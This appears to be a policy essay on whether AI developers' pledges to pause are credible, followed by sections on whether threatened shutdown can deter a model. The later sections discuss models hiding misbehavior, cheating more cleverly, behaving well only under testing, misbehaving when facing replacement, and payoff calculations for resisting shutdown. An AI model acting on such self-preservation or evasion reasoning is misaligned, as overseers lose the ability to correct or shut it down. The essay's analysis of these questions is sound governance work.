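OpenAI's work on Astra is the case in which a policy most likely affected what a developer did. The company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level in hacking. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra had, and two days later it began releasing the model with its hacking abilities restricted. Axios had already reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company was changing its policy.

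Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on its lead or on its rivals' safeguards, but it paused after failures in its own tests. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company said it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which left the decision to its judgment when such a case arose.

Because stopping also served the companies, these events are weak evidence of whether they would keep a pledge that hurt them. Suppose we initially think a developer is equally likely to be one that keeps its pledges or one that follows only its own interests. If 90% of pledge-keeping developers and 80% of self-interested ones would stop after a break-in, seeing the developer stop should raise our confidence that it keeps pledges from 50% to about 53%. If only 10% of self-interested developers would stop, our confidence should rise to 90%.

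The stoppages show that a leading developer can pause for a few weeks without its rivals' agreement and still release a leading model soon afterward. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 concerned longer pauses, which could harm a developer much more.

For a pledge to stop to be credible, the developer must also be able to stop. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later when it matters. Christiano's work had helped inspire Anthropic's original policy, and he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking only for himself. If he is right, a sincere promise to stop at the last moment could fail because the developer is no longer in control.

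### What would make it costly to break a pledge?

A developer can avoid pausing without openly breaking its word by declaring that its model is below the threshold. In the example, suppose the developer loses 6 if outsiders find out. If the chance of that is 50%, its expected loss is 3, which is less than the 5 it would lose by pausing alone. Pausing would be the better choice only if the chance were above 83%. If the rivals were pausing too, a 17% chance would be enough.

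Outside evaluators could raise that chance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. As the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These evaluators could see training logs and internal results that the public can't. But they make breaking a pledge more damaging to the company only if they can publish what they find and the company can't easily dismiss them.

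Anthropic's existing arrangements fall short of this. Under version 3.0, it must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism of it as long as they don't reveal confidential details. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund's complaint that the company largely grades its own work is therefore weaker than it was in February, though Anthropic still decides in most cases whether a model has reached a threshold.

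Laws are harder for a company to revise than its own pledges. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But a developer that must follow what it publishes has a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses these requirements in a separate document, so it can change its voluntary policy without changing the required framework.

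The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic would take in that much about every eight minutes at the annual rate reported in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Such a fine matters mainly because it would publicly confirm that the company had broken the law. An order to stop using or selling a model would be a much stronger deterrent.

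On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Breaking it might embarrass a company, but the president has said the United States won't be "putting on brakes", so he seems unlikely to punish a company for failing to pause.

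A law that required every developer to stop under the same conditions would raise the penalty and also reduce what a developer loses by stopping, from 5 to 1 in the example, because its rivals would have to stop too. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic, which blames the lack of collective action for its change of policy, should push harder for such rules than it has. An American law would still leave developers in other countries free to continue.

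### Could the prospect of shutdown deter a model?

A pledge to shut down a misbehaving system is usually easier to believe than a pledge of pointless retaliation, because shutting the system down may prevent further harm. The pledge resembles a state's threat to sabotage a rival AI project before it becomes dangerous. It is harder to believe if the misbehavior is over and the developer thinks it has fixed the cause. The developer would then lose a product and achieve little by shutting the system down, except perhaps to warn other systems.

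The threat can deter the model only if the model wants something that shutdown would take away, such as the chance to finish a task or keep running. The model must also know about the threat when it decides what to do, and believe that the developer would probably catch it misbehaving and shut it down. And it must expect to be left running if it behaves, because a model that expects to be replaced next month anyway would lose little by being shut down now.

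Suppose a model gains 4 if it gets away with misbehaving and loses 6 if the developer shuts it down. These are the opportunist's payoffs, so the chance of shutdown again has to exceed 40% to deter it. If the developer has a 50% chance of catching the model and would then shut it down 70% of the time, the overall chance is 35% and the threat fails. If the model is due to retire soon and would lose only 1, the chance would have to exceed 80%.

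It is uncertain whether current models have stable wishes of this kind. Developers mostly try to prevent misbehavior through training, which changes what a model tends to do and doesn't depend on the model fearing anything. But Christiano says that models penalized for cheating in training sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A model that feared shutdown could likewise hide its misbehavior or try to make itself hard to shut down.

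A model could have learned little from past policies about what to expect. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it would withdraw a model, or delete its weights, if it couldn't protect the model adequately. The decision depended on the model's abilities and the company's safeguards, so even a perfectly obedient model could have been withdrawn or deleted. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a penalty for misbehavior. But a later model that learned of it might conclude that it should do well in tests, but not that it should behave well when nobody is testing it.

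In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic also assured its models that it would preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional tests when they faced replacement. If a retired model's weights survive, someone could run it again, so a model that cares about its future has less reason to resist retirement.

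The same promise weakens shutdown as a threat. If keeping the weights reduces the model's loss from 6 to 2, the chance of shutdown needed to deter it rises from 40% to 67%. But the model also has less reason to resist shutdown. Suppose resisting has a 20% chance of success and lowers the model's payoff by 1 whether or not it works. Resisting is then worth 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2 if shutdown is final, and 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6 if Anthropic keeps the weights. A developer that mainly fears resistance should make shutdown less of a loss, even though this weakens deterrence.

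This promise should be easier to keep than a pledge to pause, because storing weights is a much smaller burden on a company than falling behind its rivals. For a while the promise could have conflicted with Anthropic's commitment to delete weights it couldn't secure, but version 3.0 doesn't repeat that commitment. The model still has no way to check that its weights survive or to object if they don't. It would have to rely on what it knows of Anthropic's record, which may include the history of the pause commitment.
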